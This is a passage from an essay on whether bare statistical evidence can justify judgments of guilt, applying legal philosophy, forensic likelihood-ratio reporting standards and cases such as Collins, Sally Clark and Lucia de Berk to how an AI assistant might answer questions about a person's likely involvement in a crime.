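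Moss's proposal is the most important one for assistants because it applies to "99% likely" as well as to "guilty". But it is hard to accept in the clearest cases. If people know only that 99 of the 100 prisoners attacked the guard, they seem to know that a prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to have done so. Several writers who side with Moss on verdicts would agree. Thomson says that rationality requires us to think it 60% probable that the cab was Red Cab's, and Enoch and colleagues allow that the holder of a lottery ticket may know that the ticket is very unlikely to have won.

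### A match in a DNA database

Courts sometimes convict on little more than a statistic. The police may find DNA at a crime scene, search a database, and arrest a man whom nothing else connects to the crime. An expert then testifies that the chance of a random match is, for example, one in ten million.

A DNA match with an innocent man would be a remarkable coincidence, but it would need no more special explanation than a lottery win does. Smith therefore treats these matches like other bare statistics, which makes it hard for him to justify many convictions that most people accept. American appeal courts have taken the opposite view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the judge in *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008) held that a match could be enough by itself if there was only a one-in-a-quintillion chance that someone else was the source and if casual contact could not explain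 the material. A sensitivity requirement permits these convictions, because an innocent man's DNA would most probably not have matched. Ross reports that Enoch and Fisher think their argument from incentives permits them too.

A one-in-ten-million chance that an innocent man would match is different from the chance that the man who matched is innocent. If five million men could have committed the crime, we should expect an average of 0.5 innocent matches among them, and the man the search finds is only about 67% likely to be the source. At one in a quintillion, the remaining doubts concern laboratory mistakes, identical twins, and how the material got there. Courts that accept a one-in-a-quintillion match but not a one-in-ten-million match seem to be responding to the size of the number, as defenders of probability have always recommended.

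### The probabilists' reply

Those defenders, the legal probabilists, argue from accuracy. Smith sets out their argument in *Against Legal Probabilism* before attacking it. If probabilities of guilt are well calibrated and courts convict only above 95%, at least 95% of the people they convict will be guilty. Convicting Joe the television carrier would almost certainly add one more correct verdict. Courts already accept eyewitness identifications that may well be wrong more often. Ferdinand Schoeman suggested in 1987 that the reluctance to use statistics might be just an irrational bias. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan called it an intuition in 2019 and wrote that there might be no objection in principle to such convictions.

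Smith replies that the court may not convict Joe. The evidence against him is identical to the evidence against the other 99 people who carried televisions, so convicting only some of them would be arbitrary. If the court may convict Joe, it may therefore convict all 100. But that would mean knowingly convicting an innocent person, which no court may do.

A probabilist could answer that every justice system convicts some innocent people, and that 99 correct verdicts for one mistake is an excellent record. Smith accepts that mistakes are inevitable but thinks it is much worse to reach a set of verdicts while certain that one is false. His argument is persuasive in the television and prisoner cases, where the number of innocent people is fixed in advance. It doesn't apply to the Blue Bus case, because the company could in principle have caused every accident a court held it liable for. Smith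 says he has not shown that statistical evidence can never justify a conviction.

### Tribe's warning about what numbers crowd out

Tribe had a more practical worry, that people given numbers would neglect evidence that is hard to measure. He was answering Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who had proposed in 1970 that jurors use Bayes' rule. In their example, a man is on trial for killing his girlfriend with a knife, and a palm print like his is on the handle. One person in a thousand has such a print. If the other evidence makes his guilt 25% likely, the print raises the probability to 99.7%.

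Tribe noticed that Finkelstein and Fairley had ignored the possibility that the killer wore gloves or wiped the knife, and that somebody else planted the print to frame an innocent man. If there is a 10% chance that the real killer would leave no matching print, and a 10% chance that an innocent defendant's print is there because someone framed him, the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 9, and the probability that the man did it is then about 75%. Tribe thought that if two experts could overlook something so obvious because it was awkward to put into the formula, jurors would too.

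The same thing could happen to Vell. Suppose the only record of her dinner is Orrin's diary, and there is a 10% chance he would have entered an innocent contact's name to hide whom he really met. The probability of finding the entry if she is innocent rises from 5% to 15%, and the estimate of her guilt falls from 9% to about 3%. An assistant that didn't allow for a false entry would give an estimate three times too high, and readers could not tell from the figure that it had left this out.

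Tribe also warned that relying on numbers gives more weight to some questions than others. The original calculation gave a 99.7% probability that the man had used the knife, but it did not cover whether he intended to kill. Statistics about where a person was or whom she met are usually easier to find than statistics about what she knew, and a fraud charge depends on what she knew.

The 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French army captain accused of treason, included an early example of bad statistics. Prosecution witnesses compared an incriminating document with letters from Dreyfus's home and presented the similarities in word length as remarkable. They could pick matches from a large number of word pairs, so some were bound to turn up. Counsel on both sides said they had understood none of the mathematics, but the judges convicted him. Anyone who searches thousands of emails for suspicious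 contacts can pick out coincidences in the same way.

Tribe also objected that a juror who has to estimate the probability of guilt early in a trial can't suspend judgment until the defense has spoken. He regarded the presumption of innocence as a commitment to speak of and treat accused people as innocent until a court has heard them, even if most of them are guilty. An assistant may give an estimate before the person is charged, and the person may never learn that someone asked for it.

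Tribe limited his objection to the formal use of mathematics at trial. He had used Bayes' rule himself to show how much the possibility of a frame-up mattered. Saks and Kidd (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, pointed out that a jury without numbers must rely on intuition, which has well-known biases. A juror who uses no formula may also fail to consider gloves. Tribe's argument is strongest when a calculation looks complete but isn't, and it gives an assistant good reason to list what its estimate leaves out.

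### Beliefs that wrong people

Some philosophers think a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Smith says it would be unjust to tell Joe's family and employer that he is a thief merely because 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen. He adds that silently believing it would also do Joe an injustice, though Joe would never find out.

Rima Basu has developed this idea as "doxastic wronging", which means wronging people by what one believes about them. She and others discuss the example of John Hope Franklin, a Black American historian. At a party in his Washington club on the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, a woman mistook him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. She might have said in her defense that most of the Black men in the building worked there. Basu thinks Franklin could still object to the belief itself, not just to the woman's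 manners.

In 1992 David Wasserman made a related complaint about courts, quoted by Ross, that judging a man by his group "ignores the defendant's capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past". This objection fits guilt by association, but it fits the Blue Bus Company less well, because the company chose how many buses to run. Kotsoglou, in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, accepts that demanding specific evidence is a political choice, based on respect for personal autonomy, and that science can't make that choice for a society.

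Other philosophers defend moral encroachment, the view that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence is needed to justify it. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that when a mistake would seriously harm someone, a racial generalization may be too weak a reason to accept a conclusion about that person, even if the conclusion is probably true. Ross notes that Bolinger has connected the Blue Bus puzzle with racial profiling.

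Moral encroachment explains why an accusation of fraud needs better evidence than a guess about somebody's lunch. It doesn't obviously explain why a 99% statistic should be insufficient when the word of a less reliable witness is enough, since the accusation and its stakes are the same in both cases. Defenders of moral encroachment can say that mistakes based on group membership repeatedly harm the same people. Critics answer that stakes should affect what we do but have no bearing on what is true. Withholding belief can also do moral harm, for instance when people refuse to believe a victim whose accusation is true.

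Lara Buchak distinguishes belief from credence, which is a degree of confidence. In her 2014 example, someone has stolen a phone, and the thief must be one of two people, a man or a woman. If men steal phones far more often than women, the owner should be much more confident that the man did it, but it would be wrong to blame him on that basis. Buchak concludes that blame depends on belief, and that a high credence from statistics alone may not justify belief. Her argument rules out blaming the man on this evidence, but not merely saying that he is the likelier thief.

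### From a verdict to a percentage

An assistant that gives a probability is in the same position as that second person. It has not convicted anyone, and if it answers carefully, it does not blame anyone or claim that the matter is settled. This makes several of the arguments above much weaker.

Smith's argument about the 100 televisions is the clearest example. If a court convicts all 100 people, one verdict must be false, but an assistant that says each of them is 99% likely to be a thief makes no mistake, because 100 × 0.99 is 99, the actual number of thieves. Smith grants that one could perhaps justifiably believe that Joe is very likely to have stolen the television. His requirement of normic support, Thomson's causal link and the sensitivity test are all reasons for an assistant not to write "Joe is a thief", but they are not reasons to withhold the 99%.

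The same problem arises when people act on the answer. If 100 employers each read "99%" and dismiss an employee, they will certainly have dismissed an innocent person, even though every figure was correct. The argument from incentives also applies. If landlords and employers relied on estimates based on whom a person knows, people could protect themselves only by avoiding anyone who might turn out to be a criminal, and staying honest would make little difference to their scores.

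Thomson observes that "I know that she did it" invites the listener to rely on the speaker's word, whereas "it is highly probable" does not. But she adds that moral constraints apply to the weaker statement too. In her examples, bad information harms the person who relies on it. When a user asks about Vell, a mistake mostly harms Vell, who can't ask how the assistant reached its figure or decide how far to trust it. That seems a reason for the assistant to take more care than Thomson's examples require, though it does not follow that silence is always the most careful answer.

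Tribe's warning about crowding out still applies almost in full, because it was always about numbers. It covers any percentage that omits mistaken identity, planted evidence or the person's state of mind, and it would justify withholding a figure whenever those omissions might change the answer greatly and the assistant can't estimate them. Moss's view would also still apply if she is right that a bare statistic may fail to give us knowledge even of a probability. Moral encroachment is harder to extend from beliefs to probabilities. An assistant that lowered its estimate for Vell from 9% to 1% because the accusation was serious would be misreporting the evidence, even if it did so out of kindness.

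Opponents of numbers also cannot simply tell an assistant to ignore group statistics, because in Vell's case the group statistic protects her. Someone who ignored the 1% base rate and started from even odds would multiply them by the same ratio of 10 for the dinner and conclude that she was 91% likely to be guilty. Most people who know a criminal belong to groups in which nearly everyone is innocent, unlike the groups in all of the philosophers' cases, where most people are guilty.

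These arguments all object to findings against a person, so none of them directly forbids an assistant to say that Vell is probably innocent. To justify a rule against every number, including the 9%, opponents of numbers have to use a point from the other side, that if an assistant gives only low figures, people will read each refusal as an accusation. They can accept this and conclude that an assistant should give neither low figures nor high ones, though that would leave the rumor among Vell's neighbors unanswered.

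## The case for reporting only the strength of the evidence

An assistant can help Nora Vell's neighbors judge the rumor about her without giving a probability of guilt. It can explain how strongly her dinner with Paul Orrin supports the suspicion and leave them to decide what to believe. Many forensic scientists already take this middle position under written rules, and several well-known trials went wrong when experts did not.

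### How forensic scientists divide the work

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2024) describes the method in a guideline from 2015. The expert starts with two competing accounts of what happened, usually the prosecution's and the defense's, and works out the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the laboratory findings are under one account than under the other. The expert's report should state the probability of the findings under each account, never the probability that either account is true.

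If there is only one account, there is no ratio, and the expert can't say how strong the evidence is. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, tells experts in this situation not to write that their findings are "consistent with" the prosecution's account, because the findings may be just as consistent with another one. An assistant that calls Vell's dinner "consistent with" a conspiracy makes the same mistake, since the dinner is also consistent with a friendship.

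The two accounts also have to differ on the point in dispute. ENFSI describes a man accused of a sexual assault who has the victim's DNA on his hands and says it came from ordinary social contact. An expert could report a very large ratio for the DNA being the victim's rather than a stranger's. But the man doesn't deny that it is hers, and a court might mistake the ratio for overwhelming evidence of the assault. Similarly, nobody disputes that the phone number in Orrin's address book is Vell's.

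Experts leave guilt to the court partly because the court knows more about the case. A glass specialist knows how many fragments a breaking window leaves on a sleeve, but hasn't heard the alibi witness. To give a probability of guilt, the specialist would have to allow for the alibi, and a court that then weighed the alibi itself would count it twice. Guilt also depends on legal ideas such as dishonesty and recklessness, which no laboratory can measure. The Regulator reserves findings of guilt for the judge or jury, and advises experts asked questions beyond their science that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers".

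Both bodies try to protect the estimate from bias. The Regulator wants laboratories to keep irrelevant information, such as previous convictions, away from the examiner. ENFSI asks experts to write down what they would expect to find under each account before they see the results, so that these can't shape their expectations. An assistant asked about Vell has usually read the accusation, the evidence and other people's opinions together, so it would struggle to follow either precaution.

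### Putting the ratio into words

Laboratories often report the ratio in words. SWGDAM, an American working group on DNA analysis, traces the practice to a scale that Ian Evett proposed in 1987. The Netherlands Forensic Institute says in *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) that it has used likelihood ratios in all its work areas since 2010 and that its examiners usually express them in words. The scales of ENFSI and the Regulator are similar but not identical.

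| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: "the findings are ..." | Regulator: "the observations are ..." |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 to 10 | slightly more probable | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | more probable | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | appreciably more probable | much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | much more probable | very much more probable |

"Much more probable" therefore means a ratio in the hundreds on the Regulator's scale and in the thousands on ENFSI's. Sherman Kent ran into the same problem with "serious possibility". The Regulator's remedy is to print the whole scale next to the conclusion. The Regulator also suggests a standard warning that, even if the observations are more probable under one account, it does not follow that this account is more likely to be true. The evidence of Vell's dinner has a ratio of 10, on the border between "slightly more probable" and "more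 probable", but she is still probably innocent.

### Collins and Clark

The prosecutor's figures in the Collins robbery trial were 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard, 1 in 4 for a man with a mustache, 1 in 3 for a white woman with blond hair, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car, and 1 in 10 for a yellow convertible. Their product is 1 in 12 million. But the features were not independent. If every bearded man also had a mustache, for instance, the result would be 1 in 3 million.

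The Supreme Court of California, in *People v. Collins* (1968), called mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society" and held that Malcolm Collins should not have had his guilt "determined by the odds", though it wrote that it saw no inherent incompatibility between mathematics and law. According to Time magazine's *Decisions: Trial by Mathematics*, the judges called the prosecutor's figure "wild conjecture". They added that no equation could prove that the robbers had the features the witnesses described, or that only one such couple lived in the Los Angeles area.

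The chance that a second couple fits the description is larger than most people would guess. Suppose a description fits one couple in 12 million, and 12 million couples could have been in the area. On average, one couple would match, but if at least one does, there is about a 42% chance that another does too. Jurors who commit the prosecutor's fallacy overlook this chance.

Sally Clark's trial also combined assumed independence with the prosecutor's fallacy. Clark was an English solicitor whose two baby sons died within weeks of birth, one in 1996 and the other in 1998. The pediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The Court of Appeal's *R v Clark* (2003) records that a jury convicted her of both murders in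 November 1999 by a majority of 10 to 2.

Squaring the figure assumes that one death has no bearing on the other, but genes or conditions at home may put some families at greater risk. If, for illustration, a family that had lost one baby this way had a 1 in 100 chance of losing the next, the figure for two deaths would be about 1 in 850,000. The fallacy was even easier to commit here than in Collins. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is natural to call Meadow's figure "the probability that the babies died by innocent means", and then to hear it as the probability that the mother is innocent.

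Double murders of infants are also extremely rare, and a jury would have to compare how often they happen with how often two infants in one family die naturally. In a hypothetical country where two natural deaths strike one family in 73 million and a parent kills two babies in one family in 500 million, about seven out of eight of these double deaths would be natural. The likelihood ratio for the deaths alone is 1, because both babies would have died under either explanation. A forensic expert following ENFSI's rules would have had to report that the deaths alone favored neither explanation, and the jury would have had to look to the medical evidence.

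Medical evidence eventually freed her. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003 because the jury had never learned of a microbiology report indicating that her second son had probably died of a bacterial infection. According to the Law Gazette's *Court of Appeal*, the judges later found in their full judgment that the 1 in 73 million figure was very likely "grossly overstated". They did not have to decide whether the statistic alone made the convictions unsafe, but they thought it would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal, according to a legal summary in the LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*. In its *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), the Royal Statistical Society had already complained that judges in an earlier appeal saw no need to examine the statistical experts in person.

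### Lucia de Berk and the choice of what to count

The case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch pediatric nurse, is closer to the questions people ask assistants, because much of the suspicion rested on where she had been. In 2003 a court convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders, and in 2004 an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven. A criminologist testified that the probability of so many deaths occurring on her shifts by chance was 1 in 342 million. In a report for the Royal Statistical Society, Green and colleagues describe how that number was discredited.

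The criminologist had multiplied three p-values, one for each hospital where the nurse had worked. Each p-value was the probability of seeing at least that many deaths if the nurse's patients were at no extra risk. Multiplying p-values can make a nurse look guilty just for changing jobs often. A nurse with an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 at each of 20 hospitals would get a combined figure of less than one in a million.

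The larger problem was selective counting. After a child's sudden death turned gossip about de Berk into an accusation, hospital officials looked back and classed eight other deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious. Suppose, for example, that an innocent nurse works a quarter of all shifts, and five of a ward's 20 deaths occur on them, as we would expect. Reviewers who know she is under suspicion call four of her five deaths suspicious, but only three of the other 15. Suspicious deaths then appear four times as frequent when she is at work.

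Even accurate counts can mislead. On some wards, most deaths occur in the morning, when most nurses are on duty, so more deaths occur while a typical full-time nurse is at work than while she is away. A conscientious nurse also checks her patients more often and discovers deaths that a careless nurse would leave for the next shift to find. On de Berk's ward, the rise in deaths coincided with a decision to move babies with genetic birth defects there from intensive care. After statisticians challenged the calculation, it appeared that the probability of so many deaths by chance may have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

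Green and colleagues recommend that pathologists decide which deaths are suspicious before they learn who was on duty. They also stress that medical staff rarely murder patients. The prior odds that any one staff member is a murderer are about one in millions, so coincidence could remain the better explanation even if a cluster of deaths were a million times more probable with a murderer than without one. At the 1988 trial of Jane Bolding, an American nurse, an epidemiologist put the chance of a coincidence at one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the prosecutors had shown at most that she was present.

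Asking an assistant about Vell leads to the same kind of one-sided count. If it searches for her name alongside Orrin's, it will find the dinner and the photograph. It usually won't search for the other few hundred people in his address book, and if half of them also dined with him that week, the dinner is almost no evidence against her.

The Royal Statistical Society has since raised these problems in the case of Lucy Letby, an English nurse serving a whole-life sentence for murdering seven newborn babies. In *The RSS writes to the chair of the Lucy Letby inquiry*, it warned the public inquiry that it is hard to draw conclusions from clusters of deaths. In a later *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case*, the Society clarified that the inquiry would consider whether hospital data should have raised concerns earlier, but not the use of statistics in trials. A pattern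 too weak to convict anyone can still be a good reason to look for other evidence. Doctors first worried about Harold Shipman, the English physician who murdered his patients, because so many of them died, but the case against him depended on altered wills and medical records.

### *R v Adams* and *R v T*

If the expert supplies only the ratio, jurors have to combine it with everything else they have heard. When Denis Adams was tried for rape in England in the 1990s, the prosecution depended on a DNA match. The victim had not picked him out, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. A statistician for the defense showed the jurors how to put numbers on this other evidence and combine them with the match using Bayes' rule. The jury convicted Adams, and a second jury did the same after the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial. The court then dismissed his second appeal and disapproved of presenting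 the method to juries in such cases.

Franklin defends Bayesian reasoning in *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems*, but he sympathizes with the judges. He complains of "excitable counsel" who urged jurors to pluck priors "out of the air", and agrees with critics that nobody can reliably obtain such numbers from jurors. But he thinks people can reason well about evidence without exact figures. A theory becomes more probable when something it predicts turns out to be true, and much more probable when the prediction was surprising. The judges' objection to arithmetic in the jury room therefore doesn't rule out explaining to a jury why a low prior matters.

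In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal considered a footwear examiner's use of a likelihood ratio. The examiner had compared a murder suspect's shoes with marks at the scene, calculated the ratio from rough figures for how common the pattern and size were, and reported the result only in words. The court quashed the conviction and ruled that experts should not use such formulas without a firm statistical basis. Many forensic statisticians were dismayed. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) calls the ruling an "infamous" example of judges misunderstanding likelihood ratios. Still, the court was right to be troubled that the examiner's report did not show where the figures came from.

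The worry about invented numbers persists. Simple Justice's *Beware The "Likelihood Ratio"* (2017), a lawyer's blog post, reports that two experts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology thought likelihood ratios could let personal preference into testimony. ENFSI lets experts rely on experience where data are lacking, but requires them to express their estimates as numbers between 0 and 1, justify those numbers, and consider how different numbers would change the ratio.

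The Regulator is stricter. An expert with a large and relevant data set may report the ratio to two significant figures, and one with limited data should give only its order of magnitude. An expert relying only on experience must use words, admit that other experts may well disagree, and not imply a particular number. The Regulator also thinks that a single observation is unlikely to have a ratio above 1,000 unless good data support it.

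### What lay readers make of a ratio

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how well laypeople understand likelihood ratios. In many of the experiments, researchers asked people how likely it was that a suspect was guilty or had left a trace, told them the expert's ratio, and asked again. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives the ratio the person effectively used. If Vell's neighbor hears "ten times more probable" and moves from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 3 to 99, they have used a ratio of 3.

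People nearly always used a smaller ratio than the expert gave. After hearing a ratio of one million, the typical participant often used one below ten. People usually gave more weight to stronger evidence, but Morrison and colleagues suspect that they notice little more than whether a ratio is above or below a single threshold, somewhere between 100 and 450. Some of the discounting may be sensible. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, found that 541 people gave the same ratio more weight when it described DNA than when it described a shoeprint, and someone who thinks that shoeprint examiners make mistakes ought to discount what they report.

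Readers can also misunderstand the verbal scale. ENFSI allows experts to write that findings give "weak support" to an account, but warns that readers may take this as support for the opposite account. In an experiment in the review, 64% of people who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support for guilt responded as if it pointed toward innocence. Printing the whole scale reduced this to 32%, and giving a number instead reduced it to 13%. Most social ties are weak evidence, so an assistant that used the phrase "weak support" would often confuse its readers, though the mistake would favor the accused.

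The prosecutor's fallacy does the opposite. A reader who mistakes a ratio of 10 for odds of 10 to 1 will think Vell is 91% likely to be guilty. In the two studies that tested this with numerical ratios and people's own estimates, 8% to 17% of participants gave answers that fit the fallacy. People did far worse when researchers showed them a statement of the fallacy and asked whether it was correct. In one group, 93% failed to recognize the mistake, though some may have agreed only because the wording looked familiar.

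Explaining the ratio hardly helps people understand it. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of an expert's testimony, with or without an explanation of what the ratio meant. About 3% of those who heard the explanation clearly used the ratio as given, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. The fallacy appeared in 13% of answers with the explanation and 17% without it. Thompson and colleagues did not consider this convincing evidence of better understanding.

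None of the 17 papers tested the sentence the Regulator now recommends, in which the observations are "more probable" if one account is true rather than the other. This wording is logically correct, but nobody yet knows whether ordinary readers understand it better than the alternatives.

### An answer about Nora Vell

Suppose a neighbor asks an assistant how likely it is that Vell helped Orrin prepare the false invoices. An answer modeled on ENFSI's rules might read as follows.

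> I can tell you how strong the public evidence is that she helped him, but not how likely it is that she did. The main evidence is a dinner they had in the week of the first false invoice. I compared two possibilities: that she helped to prepare the invoices, or that she was an ordinary business contact who met him for ordinary reasons. My rough guess is that half of the people who helped him would have had dinner with him that week, compared with about one in twenty of his ordinary contacts. That would make the dinner about ten times as probable if she helped. Nobody has measured these rates, and with other reasonable guesses the ratio could be as low as 3 or as high as 20. If she is a relative of his, the dinner is very weak evidence. I haven't counted the photograph of them separately because it was taken at the same dinner, and her number in his address book doesn't help because he would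 have had it in either case. The ratio doesn't make her ten times more likely to be guilty than innocent, because that also depends on how likely her guilt was before anyone knew about the dinner, which I haven't estimated. Even if she did help with the invoices, I have found nothing to show that she knew they were false.

The neighbor can challenge any step of this reasoning. Someone who knows that Orrin dined with half the town can correct the one-in-twenty figure, and the ratio then falls to 1. The answer also excludes two items that people gossiping would have counted against her.

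The Regulator would object to the second paragraph because the assistant has no data and no record of testing its guesses against known cases. Under the Regulator's rules, the assistant could say only that the dinner is "more probable" if Vell helped, and it would have to admit that its judgment is untested. The numbers make the reasoning easier to check, but they also make the assistant's guesses look like measurements.

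### Ratios without data

Critics of the middle position say that the words "rough guess" obscure the weakest part of the model answer. Forensic scientists have collections of glass, fibers and DNA profiles, and can break windows to see where the fragments go, but nobody has comparable data on how often fraudsters have dinner with innocent bookkeepers.

Trained people also guess frequencies badly. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners' estimates of how often particular features occur were off by 20 percentage points on average. If the assistant made an error of that size and put the rate of dinners among Orrin's innocent contacts at 5% when it was really 25%, it would report a ratio of 10 instead of 2. ENFSI says that an expert who cannot assign a ratio cannot evaluate the evidence. An assistant that applied this strictly could not say how strong most friendships,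 flights and dinners are as evidence.

The objection is strong against numerical ratios, but the middle position still has some use. We don't need data to see that the address book is poor evidence once we know that Vell did business with Orrin, because he would have had her number whether or not she helped him. Many other names in records are weak evidence for the same reason. An assistant can also say which innocent explanation would matter most and what somebody could check. For a few associations, it may have real figures, such as the number of guests at an event.

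The ratio also depends on what the assistant has already assumed. The model answer compares Vell with Orrin's other contacts, so the prior already accounts for her knowing him. A reader who counts their acquaintance again as evidence will overestimate the probability that she is guilty. A reader who starts from the rate of fraud among all adults in the city, and multiplies only by the ratio for the dinner, will probably underestimate it. The assistant therefore has to say which prior its ratio fits, rather than leave the prior entirely to the reader.

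### Who supplies the prior

In a courtroom, the people who supply the prior have heard both sides, and the judge has told them to presume innocence. A neighbor who asks an AI assistant after hearing a rumor may reason that Vell either did it or didn't, start from even odds, and arrive at a 91% probability of guilt instead of 9%.

People may well start from even odds. In the video experiment by Thompson and colleagues, a substantial share of participants said before hearing the expert that the two accounts were equally likely. The questionnaire may have encouraged this answer by listing it as one of three options in the first question, but an assistant's users could easily make the same choice when they know only that somebody has accused her.

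Supporters of the middle position can answer that the assistant could list the results for several priors, from 1% for a prior of 0.1% to 91% for a prior of 50%. This would show the neighbor how much his starting point matters, but it may not prevent the fallacy. In one experiment in the review by Morrison and colleagues, 9% of people who received this kind of chart gave answers that fit the fallacy, compared with 8% of those who received only the ratio. The neighbor could also choose the 50% line and claim that the assistant gave him the 91%.

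Leaving out the prior is also less neutral than it sounds, because the low base rate is the fact that most favors Vell. Green and colleagues stress the equivalent fact about nurses before they discuss any particular cluster of deaths. The model answer would be fairer if it added that most of a convicted fraudster's business contacts had no part in the fraud. But the assistant would then be starting to supply the prior itself, and would have to choose which group to compare Vell with.

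## Whether there is a right number: base rates and reference classes

An assistant has to decide who counts as being like Nora Vell before it can tell her neighbors that most people like her are innocent. Her 1% prior was the base rate for business contacts of convicted fraudsters, but she also belongs to other groups, such as bookkeepers and former members of a sailing club. Each group has its own base rate, and Bayes' rule works equally well with any of them.

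Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, traces it to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach, who both thought of probability as a frequency within a group. Using every known fact about Vell doesn't help, because she is the only person who fits all of them. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that nobody can draw a statistical inference from a class of one.

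### One man in three groups

Suppose the police seize an offender's records. The records name 5,000 people, 50 of whom took part in his crime. The 5,000 include 200 people who traveled with him, 20 of whom took part, and 2,000 tradespeople who worked on his houses, 2 of whom took part. Leon Tarn, an invented electrician, belongs to all three groups.

Tarn also went to the offender's parties. Across all the records, 80% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent did so, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. If we start from the travelers, the odds that Tarn took part are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, which is a probability of 8/17, or about 47%. The other groups give very different answers.

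| Group | Took part | Prior | After the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| People named in the records | 50 of 5,000 | 1% | about 7.5% |
| People who traveled with the offender | 20 of 200 | 10% | about 47% |
| Tradespeople | 2 of 2,000 | 0.1% | about 0.8% |

The highest figure is about 59 times the lowest, even though all the counts and arithmetic are correct. The user may also choose the group without noticing. Someone who asks about "a man who flew with him" will probably get a higher number than someone who asks about "an electrician who did his wiring", though both are asking about Tarn.

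Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. That rules out the 7.5%, because the travel figure uses more information, since all the travelers are named in the records. His advice doesn't settle the choice between 47% and 0.8%, because neither the travelers nor the tradespeople are a subgroup of the other. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) define the problem for a single person as overlapping groups with different rates, neither inside the other.

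We would like to know the rate among tradespeople who traveled. Suppose there were ten. Only two tradespeople are guilty, so the rate among these ten is between 0% and 20%. It could be lower than the rates in both larger groups, or higher than both. Ten people are also too few for a firm estimate. If people like them had a 25% chance of being guilty, a group of ten would still contain no guilty person about 6% of the time.

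Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with a version of the rodeo puzzle that they take from Renée Jorgensen Bolinger. Only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid, including nine of the ten Boy Scouts and two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only spectator who is both a Scout and a Canadian, so the probability that he did not pay seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the group. The figures show that he must have paid, although Roth and Tolbert say that we lack data on Canadian Scouts. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them was counted twice, and that can only be Alfred. None of the three percentages takes this overlap into account. If eleven people had paid, the figures would not settle whether Alfred was one of them.

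### When travel and parties overlap

We can also reach 47% by starting from all 5,000 people and treating the travel as evidence. Forty percent of the guilty traveled with the offender, compared with about 3.6% of the innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 11. The odds become 1/99 × 11 × 8, which is again 8 to 9. An analyst can treat travel as part of the prior or as evidence and get the same answer, provided that nobody counts it twice.

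Both routes assume that attending the parties is as strong a sign of guilt among travelers as among everyone else. If it is, 16 of the 20 guilty travelers and 18 of the 180 innocent ones attended. But perhaps people traveled with the offender in order to attend his parties. Then all 200 travelers would have attended, and once we knew that Tarn had traveled, learning that he went to the parties would not change his probability of guilt. It would be 10%, and treating travel and attendance as independent evidence would make it nearly five times too high.

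| Guilty travelers at the parties | Innocent travelers at the parties | Probability for Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 18 of 180 | about 47% |
| 18 of 20 | 90 of 180 | about 17% |
| 20 of 20 | 180 of 180 | 10% |
| 16 of 20 | 4 of 180 | 80% |

All four rows are compatible with a likelihood ratio of 8 across the whole 5,000, so an assistant given only that ratio could not determine which row was correct. In the last row, the innocent travelers were mostly pilots and contractors who left before the parties began, so assuming independence makes the estimate too low.

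Treating social ties as independent usually makes the estimate too high instead, as it did when Vell's dinner, photograph and sailing club counted as three separate facts. To avoid this, the assistant should ask how many of the innocent people who fit the earlier items would also fit each new one. Almost every innocent person in a flight log would also be on the hotel bill for the same trip, so the bill adds very little evidence.

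### Why a name is in the file

The people named in the records fall into groups with different rates of guilt. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 people appear only in address books, guest lists or invoices, and 5 of them are guilty. Another 900 appear in personal emails, and 10 of them are guilty. The remaining 100 appear in a ledger of secret payments, and 35 of them are guilty. The overall rate is still 1%, but it is about 0.1% for the first group and 35% for people in the ledger. Somebody who checks why Tarn's name is in the records will therefore learn far more about the probability that Tarn is guilty than somebody who only confirms that the name appears.

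In February 2026, members of the US Congress made public several names from the Epstein files without this information. Ro Khanna and Thomas Massie, who had led the congressional effort to release the files, visited the Justice Department to read a less redacted version. According to NOTUS, a news outlet, they told reporters that at least six people warranted further investigation because of their associations with Epstein. That night the department unredacted 16 names on a list that had shown only Epstein and his convicted accomplice, Ghislaine Maxwell.

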